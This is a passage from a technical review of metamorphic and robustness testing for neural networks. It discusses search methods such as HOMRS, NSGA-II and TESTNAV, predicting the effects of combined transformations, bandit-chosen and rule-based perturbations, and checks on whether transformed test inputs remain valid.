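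The measure is slow to compute. On MNIST, calculating it directly for one new image takes about 60,000 trace comparisons, roughly 6,000 within the image's own class and 54,000 outside it. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that the number of distance calculations for a whole test suite is quadratic, and they released an equivalent program that cut the evaluation time by up to 97%. The slowness is a particular problem in a search like HOMRS, because every new candidate set produces new images whose surprise must be calculated. Tambon and colleagues therefore ran fewer iterations with this measure.

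With neuron coverage as a goal, the chosen sets had an average kill ratio of 76% on the MNIST calibration images and 43% on the SVHN ones, compared with 65% and 39% with surprise coverage. The search with surprise coverage was shorter, which could explain its lower ratios, so these results don't show that neuron coverage is the better goal. How much the surprise coverage results varied between runs is also unclear, because the paper reports the same standard deviation for both MNIST results to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

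### How NSGA-II handles several goals

One set can have a higher kill ratio than another but a worse similarity, so the three goals do not produce a single ranking. HOMRS uses a standard method for such problems, NSGA-II (nondominated sorting genetic algorithm II), described in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidates, combines and alters them to make new ones, and keeps the better ones.

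NSGA-II decides what counts as better by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. Take four candidate sets with made-up scores:

| Candidate set | Neuron coverage (higher is better) | Similarity (lower is better) | Kill ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 80% | 0.85 | 60% |
| R | 82% | 0.90 | 70% |
| S | 79% | 0.88 | 55% |
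| U | 81% | 0.91 | 65% |

Q dominates S, and R dominates U. Neither Q nor R dominates the other, since R has the higher kill ratio and Q has the lower similarity. No candidate dominates Q or R, so they form the Pareto front. After NSGA-II sets Q and R aside, S and U form the next front.

Within a front, NSGA-II ranks candidates higher the farther they lie from their neighbours, to keep a wide range of compromises. It measures this with the crowding distance. For each goal, it sorts the front by score and divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours by the full range of scores, then adds the results for all goals. If four sets on a front have kill ratios of 50%, 52%, 60% and 90%, the set at 52% gets (60 − 50) ÷ 40 = 0.25 for that goal and the set at 60% gets (90 − 52) ÷ 40 = 0.95. The sets at the two ends get an infinite distance, so they rank above all the sets between them.

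One generation works as follows, with the population of 50 from the earlier version of HOMRS:

1. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing two candidates and keeping the one on the better front, or the less crowded one if they share a front.
2. Make 50 children from the parents by crossover and mutation.
3. Put parents and children together and sort all 100 into fronts.
4. Fill the next population with the best front, then the one after it, and so on. When a front no longer fits, keep its least crowded members.

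Step 3 selects from parents and children together, so a good set is not lost just because its children are worse. Deb and colleagues call this elitism.

HOMRS applies crossover at a rate of 80%, combining parts of two parent sets into new ones. It applies mutation at a rate of 20%, in one of three forms. In 70% of cases, mutation changes the strength of a step, for example turning a rotation of 6 degrees into one of 7. In 20%, it removes a step, which is how chains end up with fewer than three steps. In 10%, it replaces a step with a new random one. Tambon and colleagues chose these probabilities by experiment, so that the search explores close to good candidates more often than it starts afresh.

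The earlier version ran this for 1,000 generations on subsets of 100 images. If each generation scores 50 new sets of five chains, that makes

50 × 1,000 × 5 × 100 = 25 million runs of the network

for one subset. Trying all 216,000 compositions from the earlier grid on the same 100 images would take 21.6 million runs, after which a greedy choice requires only counting. At this budget, the genetic algorithm saves no runs over the grid. It can set strengths more finely than ten steps per transformation, and it can take the other two goals into account. But Tambon and colleagues compared its sets only with random ones, so it remains unknown whether they beat a greedy choice from a grid.

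### Restarts, subsets and the final choice

HOMRS restarts the search five times, each time on a subset with 10% of the calibration images, because scoring every candidate on the whole set would be slow and a single search may find chains that suit only one sample of images.

The method enriches each subset with images the network is uncertain about. It finds them by running each image through the network several times, with some neurons switched off at random, and measuring how much the answers vary. A transformation is more likely to break the uncertainty constraint on these images, so including more of them makes the search more conservative.

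Each restart ends with a Pareto front that may hold many sets, and the tester needs only one. In the earlier version, Tambon and colleagues pick one set from each front so that the chosen sets are as alike as possible, and then average their strengths. This calls for a measure of how alike two chains are, which is separate from the similarity goal of the search. They compare two chains step by step:

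- If the steps are of different kinds, such as a rotation and a blur, the similarity is 0.
- If they are of the same kind, rescale their strengths to run from −1 to 1. The similarity is then 1 − d ÷ (2√n), where d is the distance between the strengths and n is the largest number of strengths any transformation takes, here 2.

The similarity of the chains is the average similarity of their steps. For example, rotations of 8 and 4 degrees become 0.8 and 0.4, so d = 0.4 and their similarity is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2.83 = 0.86. If the next steps are identical, their similarity is 1, and if the last steps are different kinds of transformation, theirs is 0. The similarity of the chains is then (0.86 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.62.

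Picking similar sets matters because averaging can cancel out the transformations the search found. A rotation of 8 degrees and one of −8 degrees may each cause many failures, but their average is no rotation. Even an average of similar sets may not lie on any of the fronts, so the tester has to measure its kill ratio again. In the later version, Tambon and colleagues also discard any set with a transformation that breaks the uncertainty constraint.

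### What the settings change

In the later version, Tambon and colleagues studied three settings: the number of evaluations in the search, the number of subsets, and the percentage of uncertain images in each subset. They averaged three runs for each combination, so small differences may be noise.

They compared searches of 100, 200 and 400 evaluations. Longer searches tended to produce sets with a higher kill ratio and lower similarity, but had little effect on neuron coverage. These budgets look much smaller than the one in the earlier version. If an evaluation means scoring one candidate set, 200 evaluations on a subset of 1,000 images take 200 × 5 × 1,000 = 1 million runs.

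For a fixed number of evaluations, using more subsets improved results on all three goals but required more computation. More subsets may help because a set chosen using several samples is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one sample.

Tambon and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of using fewer uncertain images. In the discussion of the results, they write that fewer uncertain images gave better scores on the three goals, but that the resulting sets were more likely to break the uncertainty constraint on the full calibration or test images. They repeat this in the conclusion and explain that they used a higher percentage in their experiments to avoid the problem. In the boxed summary of the same results, however, they write that more uncertain images improve the scores and make a violation more likely.

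The discussion and the conclusion are probably right. Strong transformations are more likely to break the constraint during the search when the subset contains many uncertain images. With fewer, the search can accept stronger transformations, which change more answers but may fail the check on the full set. A tester who followed the boxed summary and added uncertain images to raise the kill ratio would probably lower it.

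## What other kinds of transformation can be reused across inputs?

HOMRS applies the same five chains of transformations to every new image. A tester can also learn once, and then reuse, the strength of each transformation in a fixed list, a policy that selects a transformation based on the input, a list of rules for rewriting sentences, or a second neural network that changes each image differently.

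| Kind | Result of the learning | Data | Use on a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | One strength for each transformation in a list | Accuracy on a whole dataset | Apply the same strengths |
| Selection policy | A function from image features to a transformation | Results of earlier tests, one image at a time | Compute the features and apply the chosen transformation |
| Text rules | A few search-and-replace rules | Paraphrases that changed a model's answer | Apply each rule that matches |
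| Trained generator | The weights of a second network | Many images and the tested network's answers to them | Run the second network once |

### Configurations for a whole dataset

A configuration sets a strength for each transformation in a list and applies the list, in a fixed order, to every input in a dataset. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for configurations that make a model lose much of its accuracy but keep the inputs close to the originals.

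Each transformation Tᵢ has a level θᵢ, a whole number from 0 to 5, where 0 means no change. A configuration θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄) turns an input x into

π(x) = T₄(T₃(T₂(T₁(x)))),

with each transformation at its own level. For photographs, the four are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, so (1, 0, 3, 0) adds a little noise, changes the brightness moderately and leaves out the other two. Six levels for each of four transformations give 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations.

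TESTNAV gives each configuration two scores on the whole dataset:

- accuracy loss = max(accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the changed inputs, 0)
- fidelity = similarity of the changed inputs to the originals

Suppose a model correctly classifies 87 of 100 photographs but only 60 of their changed copies. The accuracy loss is 0.27. Unlike the kill ratio, this is a net figure. If the configuration made 30 correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, at least 33 answers changed, but accuracy fell by only 27 points.

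TESTNAV also scores each configuration separately, so a tester who picks the top five may find the same weakness five times. HOMRS instead scores a whole set together.

The search uses NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm that HOMRS also uses, with a population of 110 configurations. Crossover and mutation produce fractional levels, which the program rounds to whole numbers. The program stores every result so it never evaluates a configuration twice. It outputs a list of all the configurations it tried, ranked by Pareto front.

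Arif and colleagues tested the search on four datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Model | Transformations | Score on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, photographs | 10,000 | CaiT-S36 | speckle noise, glass blur, brightness, pixelation | 86.7% |
| QQP, pairs of questions | 1,000 | RoBERTa | synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |
| HumanEval, programming problems | 164 | CodeGen-2B | typing slips, letter case, spaces, line breaks | 23.2% |
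| MBPP, programming problems | 974 | CodeGen-2B | same as HumanEval | 31.9% |

On QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. On the programming problems, it writes code and is scored on how often its programs work, rather than on accuracy. Each dataset has two fidelity measures, which gives eight settings. For photographs, structural similarity compares each changed image with its original, and Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the full set of changed images with the full set of originals. For text and code, chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BERT-F1 compares the texts using a language model's internal representations.

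Running all 1,296 configurations in every setting also gave the true Pareto fronts, which contained between 12 and 30 configurations each. Of the 170 entries on the eight fronts, 140 combine two or more transformations, so a tester who tried only one at a time would miss them. The fidelity measure affects which configurations qualify. On Tiny-ImageNet, the front has 27 configurations under either measure, but the number that combine three transformations is four under structural similarity and 14 under KID.

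The main comparison measures how early each search finds the front, using the share found so far, averaged over the whole search. A random order scores about 0.5 because it has found about half of the front by the halfway point. Greedy search starts from a random configuration, moves one level at a time to the best neighbour and restarts when no neighbour is better. The single-score genetic algorithm uses the same crossover and mutation as TESTNAV. Both rank configurations by one number, the lower of accuracy loss and fidelity.

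| Setting | TESTNAV | Greedy | Single-score genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, structural similarity | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
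| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV came first in three of the eight settings, and greedy search won all three BERT-F1 settings. Arif and colleagues conclude that their method helps when the front is broad. If breadth means the number of configurations on the front, the last row contradicts this, because its front is the largest, with 30 configurations, and greedy search still found it sooner.

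To recover a complete front, TESTNAV had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space, or about 464 to 1,157 configurations. The paper reports that this was up to 2.15 times faster than the other searches that found the complete front. At the upper end the saving is small, because a random order finds the last member of a front of 12 to 30 after 92% to 97% of the space on average. Even the best case takes a lot of computation for a large dataset, since 464 configurations on 10,000 images require 4.64 million runs of the network.

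Another experiment removed each of the two scores in turn. Searching for accuracy loss alone did badly, at 0.185 to 0.384. Searching for fidelity alone, which ignores the model's errors, scored 0.612 to 0.771. The top of that range is higher than TESTNAV's best result, so in at least one setting the search did better without the accuracy-loss score. This result only weakly supports the paper's claim that both scores are necessary.

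The search settings may also make TESTNAV look better than it is. Arif and colleagues chose them by running all 64 combinations on the same four datasets used in the comparison, and the single-score genetic algorithm had to use the settings chosen for TESTNAV. They also did not score the chosen configurations on held-out inputs. This matters most for HumanEval, where one problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a few lucky results could put a configuration on the front.

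### Predicting combinations from pairs

A tester who cannot afford hundreds of configurations could measure the simple ones and predict the rest. The same team built a system for this, which Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, describe. It measures every configuration with at most two active transformations. With four transformations and five non-zero levels, that means

1 unchanged + 20 single + 150 pairs = 171 configurations,

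which leaves 1,125 to predict. The quantity it predicts is robustness, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

The simplest way to predict robustness to combined transformations is to assume that they act independently and multiply their robustness scores. If the model is right on 90% of images after scaling, 80% after a contrast change and 70% after blur, the predicted score for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The paper proposes a statistical test that checks the independence assumption by comparing such products with the scores measured for pairs of transformations.

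Each score already includes the model's errors on unchanged images, so multiplying three scores counts those errors three times. The paper doesn't discuss this flaw. One of the tested models is right on 82.2% of the original images. Three harmless changes would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but multiplying the scores gives 0.822³, or about 56%. The tester can avoid this by dividing each score by the original accuracy, multiplying the results together, and then multiplying by the original accuracy once.

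The paper evaluates predictions from a random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of conditions to the levels, such as whether blur is above 2, and returns the share of correct answers among the training examples that match. A training example is one configuration and a record of whether the model was right on one input. The forest can learn that blur and noise do more damage together than their product suggests, because the measured pairs contain that information.

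The pairs contain no information about what a third transformation adds. For three transformations at level 5, a tree bases its prediction on examples that lack at least one of them, so it will tend to predict too high a score if the third transformation lowers the score further.

The main experiment used three transformations at a time on five datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and the QQP questions. The system measured 91 of the 216 configurations and predicted the other 125. More than 90% of the errors were within 0.1, but that figure includes the measured configurations, which the forest had trained on. In the hardest region, where all three transformations are at level 3 or above, the largest error in average robustness was 0.109, which exceeds the 7% limit on aggregate error stated in the abstract. Errors were larger for digits and traffic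 signs than for the other datasets.

Measuring only singles and pairs cut the number of runs by 58%. The program also runs the images in batches of 100 and stops testing a configuration once the results barely change from one batch to the next. This raised the reduction to between 62% and 83% on the image datasets but made no difference on QQP. These figures leave out the runs needed to tune the forest. Arif and colleagues tuned it on real results for three transformations, which a tester who wants to skip those runs would not have.

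The 171 measured configurations are 13% of the space, a much smaller share than TESTNAV needed. The TESTNAV paper cites TestifAI but leaves it out of the comparison, so it is unknown whether a tester would find the front sooner by measuring those 171, predicting the rest and running only the most promising.

### Choosing a transformation for each input

A configuration treats every input alike, although different images may have different weak points. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) learn a policy that chooses one transformation for each image based on that image. The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler with several machines must divide coins between trying machines that might pay well and playing the one that has paid best so far. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information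 before each choice.

Here the machines are transformations, and the information is a description of the image. For each image, the program takes these steps:

1. Pass the image through an existing image network, ResNet-18, with its last layer removed. This gives 512 numbers that describe the image.
2. Feed these numbers to the policy, a small network with 16 neurons in its hidden layer, which estimates how well each transformation is likely to do. Usually pick one that looks promising, but in 10% of cases pick at random.
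3. Apply the transformation and run the tested network. The reward is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the policy in light of the reward.

The program uses seven transformations: blur, a left-right flip, an upside-down flip, conversion to grey, inversion of the colours, rotation and shear. For rotation and shear, a second bandit chooses the angle, in steps of 5 degrees. A failure at 5 degrees gives a reward of 10,000 points, and each further step halves the reward. A rotation of 10 degrees is therefore a better choice than one of 5 degrees only if it causes failures more than twice as often. The program has 59 options if every angle is counted separately.

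Spieker and Gotlieb tested an image classifier on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and averaged the results over ten runs. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original images, 72.9% after randomly chosen transformations, and 54.0% after transformations chosen by the bandit. On a second network, which locates objects in photographs, average precision fell from 54.3% to 36.3% with random choice and to 23.1% with the bandit. Each image came up only once per run, so the bandit had no earlier result for that image when it chose a transformation, which makes its score more trustworthy than a kill ratio on a calibration set.

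Random choice is a weak baseline, however. The paper also reports the effect of applying each transformation to every CIFAR-10 image (with rotation and shear at 30 degrees). Turning the images upside down made the classifier wrong on 51.1% of them (an accuracy of about 49%), so a reusable set containing only that transformation would have caused more misclassifications than the bandit did in its one pass through the data. Part of the reason is that the bandit used early images to learn and kept making some random choices. It does better with more passes, according to the paper.

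The same results suggest how much tailoring the transformation to the input could help. The upside-down flip fooled the classifier on 92.4% of horses but only 14.9% of airplanes. For dogs, inverting the colours worked best, at 70.3%. Choosing the best of the seven transformations for each class would bring the average fooling rate to 57.5%, about six points more than the upside-down flip alone. A policy that uses the details of each image might gain more than one that uses only its class.

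Using the policy takes little computation. Each new image needs one run for the source, one for the follow-up input and one of the feature network. The average time per image rose from 0.06 seconds with random choice to 0.10 seconds with the bandit.

### Rewriting rules for text

Sentences have no equivalent of a small rotation, because a single added word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, therefore learn their transformations from paraphrases. The result is a short list of search-and-replace rules, such as "replace *What is* with *What's*". The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and works as follows:

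1. For each sentence x that the model answers correctly, generate paraphrases by translating it into French and Portuguese and back into English.
2. Score how well each paraphrase x′ keeps the meaning:

   S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) ÷ P(x | x)).

P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models give to x′ as a paraphrase of x. Dividing it by the probability of getting x itself back makes the scores of different sentences comparable. The method discards paraphrases that score below a threshold, then keeps only those that change the model's answer. It turns each remaining paraphrase into candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the shortest rule is *What → Which*. Longer versions add the next word, as in *What color → Which color*, or its part of speech, as in *What NOUN → Which NOUN*. The method drops any rule that keeps the meaning in fewer than 90% of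 the sentences it changes, judged by the same score. *What → Which* fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". A greedy algorithm then chooses a limited number of rules, and a person accepts or rejects each one.

The sixth step solves almost the same problem as choosing image transformations by kill ratio. It picks a set of rules R to maximise

Σ (over sentences x) max (over rules r in R) S(x, r(x)) · c(x, r),

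where c(x, r) is 1 if rule r keeps the meaning of x and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. If every S were 1, the sum would count the sentences on which at least one rule works. The weights favour rules that stay close to the original meaning. The function still has diminishing returns, and the pool of candidates is finite, since every rule comes from a paraphrase that the program has already seen. The greedy guarantee of at least 63% therefore applies here, although it does not cover HOMRS.

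A text rule also differs from a rotation in that it applies only to sentences containing certain words, so each rule affects a small share of the inputs. In a model that answers questions about a paragraph, contracting *is* after a question word such as *what* or *who* made 70 correct answers wrong (1%), and doubling the question mark made 202 wrong (3%). In a model that answers questions about pictures, *What NOUN → Which NOUN* made 3.9% of correct answers wrong, and *color → colour* made 2.2% wrong. The errors from *What NOUN → Which NOUN* have been traced to the training data, which contained no questions beginning with "Which".

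Automatic scores don't reliably show whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, so people judged the results at two stages. In the first study, crowd workers rated single paraphrases. For questions about pictures, the program's highest-scoring paraphrase kept the meaning and changed the model's answer in 36% of comparisons, about as often as paraphrases written by people (34%). When people chose from the program's top five, the rate rose to 45%.

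The second study compared whole sets of rules. Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or natural language processing wrote up to ten rules of their own and then judged 20 generated ones. The table shows the share of correct answers that each set made incorrect.

| Task | Experts' own rules | Generated rules they accepted | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 3.0% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
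| Positive or negative film reviews | 3.3% | 10.9% | 12.5% |

Judging the generated rules was also quicker than writing rules. It took about 10 minutes instead of 17 for the picture questions, and about 5 instead of 13 for the film reviews. All 20 rules for the picture questions had passed the automatic check, but the experts accepted only 8.7 of them on average. One that they rejected replaced *on* with *in*. For the film reviews they accepted 17.3. The human check is therefore essential for some tasks. Reusable transformations make it practical because a person judges 20 rules, instead of the thousands of sentences that per-input search would produce.

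Ribeiro and colleagues measured these percentages on the same validation data that the program had drawn its rules from. The experts also worked on this data, but the program searched it far more thoroughly, so its lead may be smaller on new sentences.

The rules can also help to repair a model. At least 20 experts had accepted each of four rules for pictures and 16 for reviews. The models were then retrained with extra examples made by applying these rules to the training data. On validation sentences rewritten with the same rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. The error rate on ordinary validation data barely changed.

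These models date from 2018. More recent work applies the same idea to models that read or write programs. Some changes to a program keep its meaning by construction, such as replacing a *for* loop with an equivalent *while* loop. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers on such tests. Its suggestions for future work include studying combined transformations and testing whether the techniques carry over to other tasks and programming languages. TESTNAV has since made a start on combinations, but it changes the wording and layout of a programming problem rather than the structure of a program.

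### Trained generators

A trained generator is a neural network that takes an image and produces a change for it. Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced a well-known example, AdvGAN, in 2018. If G is the generator, the follow-up input is

x′ = x + G(x).

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains that training has three simultaneous goals: the changed image should be hard to tell from a real one, the tested network should misclassify it, and it should stay visually close to the source.

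Generators fall between per-input search and a fixed set of transformations. DeepXplore and DLFuzz run a new series of gradient steps for every image. AdvGAN does this optimization during training, so each new image needs only one run of the generator. A universal perturbation, which adds one fixed pattern to all images, takes even less computation but cannot adapt to the image. AdvGAN uses the same generator G for all images, but the output G(x) depends on the image, so it can reflect details such as the short crossbar on a particular 7.

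The rule x + G(x) is itself a transformation, but a person can't read it to see what it changes. An expert can decide once whether *What's* means the same as *What is*, or whether a digit tilted by 8 degrees keeps its class, but can't approve a generator's rule in the same way. The tester therefore has to check the generated images one by one or trust a similarity score.

Mzoughi and colleagues tested AdvGAN on three networks, using images that each network had classified correctly:

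| Images | Network | Share that AdvGAN made the network misclassify | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG16 | 83.8% | 25.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | EfficientNetB3 | 32.0% | 60.0 |

The success rate fell sharply on the larger and more varied photographs. The generator also changed these images less, with an average magnitude of 1.28 compared with 5.34 on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the drop. Results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to how well a trained generator will do on harder images.

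The times are surprisingly long for a method that needs only one run per image. The study timed each tool on only ten images, so the figures probably include the time spent training the generator. If they do, the average time per image would be much lower in a test of 10,000 images.

AdvGAN learns which changes cause failures. Wong and Kolter's learned perturbation sets, from 2020, instead learn which changes are plausible. Their training data are pairs of images, an original and a changed version, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. From these pairs, a generative model g learns to produce a changed image from an original x and a short list of numbers z. The perturbation set of x is then

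{ g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

which means every image that the model can produce from x while the length of z stays below a limit ε. Different values of z might give, for example, light from the left or a deeper shadow.

This training doesn't involve the tested network, so the same model can be used to test many networks. But the training doesn't favour changes that cause failures, so the tester still has to find values of z that do. Searching for the worst z for each image is a per-input search, though over more realistic changes. The tester can instead choose a few values of z on a calibration set and reuse them on every later image, provided that the same z has a similar effect on different images.

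## When is a transformed input still a fair test?

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. A network that answers "9" is right, but a test that expects the class to stay the same records a failure. Heavy blur turns the same 6 into a grey smudge for which no answer is right. The right answer can also change in text. If a paraphrasing program turns "Who is next to the bus?" into "Who is next on the bus?", the new question makes sense but has a different answer.

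The smudge no longer belongs to the task, so it lacks what researchers usually call validity. The upside-down 6 and the new question still belong to the task, but their correct answers have changed, so they lack what is usually called label preservation. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the domain's labels. By that definition the upside-down 6 is valid, since it reads as a 9. A valid image need not be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still be recognisable as an animal.

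Conventional software can often reject bad inputs itself, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number. An image classifier accepts any image of the right size, so an animal classifier will name an animal even when it receives a picture of a car. The tester therefore needs a separate way to check that a transformed image is still a fair test.

### Limits on pixel distance

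The simplest check, which rejects a transformed image if its pixels differ too much from the source's, can reject images that keep their class and accept images that don't. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves 2 pixels to the right, 40 pixels go dark and 40 others light up, which is a distance of √80, or about 8.9. Closing the gap that separates a 5 from a 6 may change only 10 pixels, a distance of √10, or about 3.2. A limit of 5 would reject the harmless shift and accept the edit that changes the class.

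A limit on the total change can still detect badly damaged inputs. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some digits almost completely white or black. They note that the pixel-changing tools they studied either set no limit or limit only each single change, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

### Comparing an image with the training data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, compare a changed image with the training data as a whole instead of with its source. They train a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts, on the same images as the tested network. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. A model trained only on digits rebuilds digits well and most other pictures badly. The check works as follows:

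1. Encode the image and decode it again. For each pixel, the decoder gives a mean and a spread instead of a single value.
2. Calculate how probable the original image is under those means and spreads. This is the reconstruction probability.
3. Reject the image if the probability is below a threshold.

Dola and colleagues set the threshold using examples of invalid images. For MNIST, they use the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST, which are the same size. They try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure, 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is the share of rejected images that are clothing and R is the share of clothing that the check rejects. The chosen threshold wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothing. For the house numbers in SVHN, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the invalid examples, the corresponding errors were 2.4% and 6.2%.

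Dola and colleagues then applied the check to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic. It rejected 42% of the tests on average. It rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests and over 90% of the MNIST images that DeepXplore made by covering part of the digit. In 72% of the comparisons, the rejected tests covered at least as much of the network as the accepted ones, so a search guided by coverage may increase coverage by spoiling images.

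The size of the problem depends on the generative model. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that gives an image's probability directly. It separated digits from clothing about as well as the autoencoder. But the autoencoder had rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for three MNIST networks and under 1% for a fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of the images. Both rejection thresholds came from comparing clean digits with clothing, which gives little guidance about a digit with noise in the background.

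The autoencoder's score can also guide the search. When Dola and colleagues added it to DeepXplore's objective, the total number of accepted failures from 200 source images rose from 36 to 191 across four MNIST networks. The same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so the increase does not show that people would accept more of the images. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes another framework, which adds measures of perceptual quality to a generative model. The paper cautions that distribution-aware testing still cannot guarantee that a network is safe.

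### Asking people

Riccio and Tonella compared such automatic checks with human judgement. They ran five generators on networks for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset (MNIST and SVHN), all meant to show a 5. Each generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images meant to show a pizza.

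The study recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose a class from 0 to 9 or said the image was not a digit. Every survey included one easy image to catch careless answers. The table gives the share of images that people judged valid and, among those, the share that kept the original label.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
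|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

A fair test image must be valid and keep its original label. Of Sinvad's supposed failures on house numbers, 90% were valid images, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, a 5, so only about 8% of the supposed failures were errors by the network. On ImageNet, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label, whichever tool made them.

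The human assessments have weaknesses too. Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two assessors disagreed about validity, about a quarter to a third of the house-number (SVHN) images. DLFuzz's 96% validity is therefore based on only 73 of 100 images, of which both assessors accepted 70 and rejected three. SVHN images are also small and blurry, and the paper gives no scores for unchanged ones. Some labels may have been lost because the source images were already hard to read, which could explain why even DLFuzz's slight changes appear to alter half the labels.

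The study also tested two autoencoder checks: the one from Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, which needs no invalid examples. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester chooses how many false alarms to allow. Together the two checks agreed with people on 78% of the images. They made errors in both directions:

- **Too strict.** Dola and colleagues' check rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people accepted. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so faint noise looks foreign to the model, although people can still read the digit easily.
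- **Too lenient.** Both checks accepted every ImageNet image, including four by Sinvad that people agreed showed no real object. The training photographs are so varied that an autoencoder can rebuild almost anything from their textures and edges.
- **Blind to the label.** Both checks accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, of which so few were still 5s. A clear 9 made from a 6 looks just like the training data.

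*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap between validity and label preservation. It moved the control points of digits in the areas that most influenced the network's answer. Ten people who judged a sample of the misclassified digits recognised about 90% as digits, but found that only about 70% kept the intended label. SelfOracle accepted about 95%. For film reviews, the study replaced human judges with GPT-4o-mini, a language model. At least 89% of the changed reviews passed as valid, and at least 75% kept their label. Using a language model is cheaper than asking people, but it may misread some of the same sentences as the tested model.

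### From one image to a whole transformation

These checks evaluate one image at a time, but a reusable transformation produces a new image from every source. The same tilt may be harmless for an upright 7 but make a badly slanted one unreadable. The tester therefore needs a rule for how many bad follow-up inputs disqualify the transformation.

A natural starting point is the pass rate, the share of transformed inputs that a judge accepts. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) uses models that process both images and text as judges, and reports pass rates for four image changes, with 110 images per change. When the change was an aesthetic filter, Gemini-3.5 passed 99.1% of the images and GLM-4V passed 87.3%. The rate depends on the judge, and the tester still has to choose the lowest acceptable rate.

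A test can also be bad despite a high pass rate. Suppose a transformation spoils 30 of 1,000 images, for a pass rate of 97%, and changes the network's answer on 50. If those 50 include all 30 spoiled images, 60% of the reported failures are unfair. Spoiled images are more likely than others to change the answer, so the tester should check a random sample of the failures, not of all the follow-up inputs. If at least 5% of the failures were unfair, a sample of 60 would include at least one unfair failure more than 95% of the time. TESTNAV's fidelity measures can't replace this check, because they show how closely the changed inputs resemble the originals, not whether the correct answers are the same.

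### HOMRS's uncertainty profiles

Tambon and colleagues object that checking single images gives no such rule for a transformation. Their own rule, the uncertainty constraint in the later version of HOMRS, compares the network's certainty on all the transformed images with its certainty on normal images and on noise.

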